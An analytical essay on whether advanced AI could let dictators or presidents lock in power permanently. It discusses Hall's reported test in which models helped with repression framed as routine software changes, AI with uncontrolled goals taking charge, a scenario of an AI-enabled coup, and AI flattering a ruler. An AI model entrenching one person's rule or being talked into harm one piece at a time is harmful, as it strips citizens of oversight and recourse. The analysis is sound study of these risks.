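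Nobody has good estimates of the risk. Writing for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000, and admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

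### If leaders lived much longer

On 3 September 2025, Xi, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un walked together to a military parade in Beijing, and a live microphone picked up part of their conversation. Global News' *Putin and Xi heard discussing organ transplants, immortality on hot mic* (2025) reports that Putin's translator talked about repeated organ transplants and said people could "even achieve immortality". Xi replied that some people predicted humans might live to 150 this century.

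Troianovski and Buckley's *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants* describes the exchange as small talk, and Xi was only repeating other people's predictions. It isn't evidence that either government has a programme to keep its leader alive. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that ageing affects the whole body, so repeatedly replacing one organ is unlikely to help much anyway.

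Dictators are already getting older, though. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, finds that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise mainly to better medicine and better methods of holding on to power, and he links older dictators to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Jones and Olken, by contrast, found no sign that a leader's age affected how growth changed when he died. At 80, Trump is far older than the average democratic leader, but the end date of his term restricts his time in office more firmly than his age does.

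Forethought reports that Anders Sandberg estimated, from records of political leaders, that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Dictators usually lose power to ambitious people around them, who would not age either. But the average could obscure a few rulers so secure that only old age threatens their hold on power, and they matter most to whether one leader's preferences could stay in force.

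Advanced AI could put many more rulers in that position. Suppose a dictator has an 8 per cent chance each year of losing power to a coup or revolt and a 2 per cent chance of dying or becoming too ill to rule. If those risks never changed, he would last 10 years on average. A cure for ageing alone would raise that to 12.5 years. If loyal AI cut the risk of overthrow to 0.5 per cent, he would last on average 40 years without the cure and 200 years with it.

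Longer lives would keep rulers in power for longer but wouldn't necessarily keep their policies in force, since a ruler who lives for 200 years can still change his mind. Elected presidents would face the same term limits no matter how long they lived. But American federal judges have no term limits, so a president who appointed young ones could influence the courts for a century or more.

### Whether an AI would keep to its instructions

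Current AI systems would not reliably uphold a leader's wishes. In Hall's 2026 test, even the models that refused every openly repressive request nearly always helped with repression when the task was presented as a routine software change.

A dead ruler's orders could fail in the same way if people divided a change in policy into pieces small enough for his AI officials to approve. If he had banned private schools, the AI officials might reject an open proposal to allow them, then approve the building permits, the teachers' contracts and the exam software one at a time.

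Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would reply that their argument concerns AI that doesn't exist yet. A government could also spend far more on testing one system than any company spends on a chatbot. It could simulate thousands of situations, including faked emergencies, and inspect the AI's internal workings as it responded. That is a good reply on feasibility, but an ageing ruler may die while waiting for better methods. If he hurries, he may install an AI with faults that nobody has found.

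The ruler's failure would not necessarily help anyone else. According to Forethought's paper, if developers go on building more capable AI without learning to control its goals, AI with the wrong goals can be expected to end up in charge. The people he had ruled would then be governed by AI with goals that even he had not chosen.

### Leaders who change their minds

A leader's preferences change over time, so he can't store them as one fixed set. Mao sent troops to fight the Americans in Korea in 1950 and welcomed Richard Nixon to Beijing in 1972. An AI that had preserved Mao's views from the Korean War might have treated him in 1972 as a traitor to those views.

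Most rulers would therefore want to keep the power to change the AI's goals, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody might choose to build something they couldn't later alter. But anyone who could threaten, deceive or impersonate the ruler could also use that power. An old ruler who was sick or confused would be the system's most dangerous weak point. If he died without giving the power to anyone else, the goals would stay as he left them, even if he had always meant to revise them.

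No one's preferences settle every new case. Xi has strong views about the party's leadership, but they may not determine whether an AI could join the party or count towards a quorum of the Central Committee, in which case the stored AI would have to make up an answer.

This is a serious problem for a ruler who wants his true wishes to last, but it gives little protection to the people he rules. The AI could misunderstand him and still hold the country to its misunderstanding for centuries, much as officials have enforced doubtful readings of a founder's words. Lock-in only requires preventing other people from changing the rules, which is much easier than preserving one man's exact intentions.

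### Rivals and bad information

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's strongest conclusion applies only to an institution that nobody can challenge, or one that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create. Neither Xi nor Trump is close to leading such an institution. Each faces a rival with nuclear weapons and advanced AI, which could attack his system, steal its technology or show his people a better way to live.

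But foreign examples would influence AI officials less than they influenced Soviet ones. An AI could study Western prosperity and copy useful inventions without wanting to live in the West, which would free a ruler from Caplan's dilemma. North Korea suggests that even a human elite can keep control for decades beside a much richer neighbour.

Rival states often fail to reach agreements because they don't trust each other to keep their promises. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise and give it the military power to do so. An American president and a Chinese leader could use such an AI to prevent nuclear war and to guarantee each other's rule at home. If they did, competition between the two countries would no longer be a safeguard against entrenched rule.

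A ruler might also lose control because his AI tells him what he wants to hear. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) challenges the common view that AI will make autocracies stronger. People in a dictatorship hide their opinions and officials send flattering reports, so an AI trained on this material will learn a false picture of the country. The ruler may not notice, because the picture agrees with his own beliefs. The essay warns that AI could harm autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost, *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized*).

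Al Majalla makes a similar point about Xi's government without mentioning AI. Limiting competition among senior officials may make decisions more coherent, but it also removes ways to correct mistakes. A US president who fired officials for bringing bad news would create the same problem, though he would find it harder to silence newspapers.

More capable AI might avoid the trap. It could compare official harvest figures with satellite images, for example, and show the ruler that his governors were lying. Whether it did so would depend on how his developers had trained it, and developers who feared him would have good reason to train it to give answers he liked.

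Bad information doesn't reliably bring rulers down. False grain reports contributed to the famine of the Great Leap Forward, yet Mao remained China's leader until his death, 14 years after the famine ended. With AI soldiers to protect him, a ruler could survive even larger mistakes. Farrell and his co-authors give a strong reason to think that a permanent ruler would govern badly, but a weaker reason to think that he would lose power.

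### Whether elections would prevent it

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought study, describes how this could begin in a democracy. A popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch, and demands that it prioritize his directives and check only minimally whether they are legal. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but he replaces the officials with AI, and the courts allow the change under pressure from him. Voters then choose the next president while the current one's AI runs the government.

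If the president's opponent wins, the result depends on whom the AI was built to obey. If it obeys whoever holds the office, the new president takes command of it at noon on inauguration day. If it obeys the old president personally, the new president's orders may not be carried out. The AI could also be built to put the constitution above both of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the methods that would preserve a dictator's goals could also protect a political system against any change not made through a process its people had approved, such as voting. An AI built this way would make elections harder to abolish than they are now.

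An election can therefore undo a president's policies only if someone decided beforehand that the AI must accept the result. The winner may still be tempted to use the AI to make his own preferences permanent. Suppose each president with command of advanced AI has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one has done it is about 23 per cent after five presidents and about 40 per cent after ten. Regular changes of leader limit the damage from reversible mistakes, but they also give more people the opportunity to make an irreversible one.

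The chance could fall below 5 per cent if the first few presidents strengthened the limits on their successors. Presidents who expected to lose the next election would have a selfish reason to do so. A Chinese leader who expects to stay for life has much less reason to limit the powers of his office.

A majority of voters might also approve an AI to permanently enforce their views on religion, immigration or property. This would be more democratic than one man's rule at first, but it would become less democratic each year because later generations would have no vote on it.

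Elections may also matter less if citizens lose their economic power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Governments now depend on ordinary people's work and taxes, which gives them reasons besides elections to keep those people content. If a few AI owners paid most of the taxes, a politician who ignored an election result would have less to fear from a general strike.

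The United States could reduce the danger by requiring every government AI system to stop taking a president's orders when his term ends, and by letting Congress and the courts test before each election whether the systems would do so. Trump's last day in office is fixed, so engineers could write the date into the systems now. That would not settle whom the AI should obey after a disputed election. China has no equivalent date, because only Xi can say when his rule is supposed to end.
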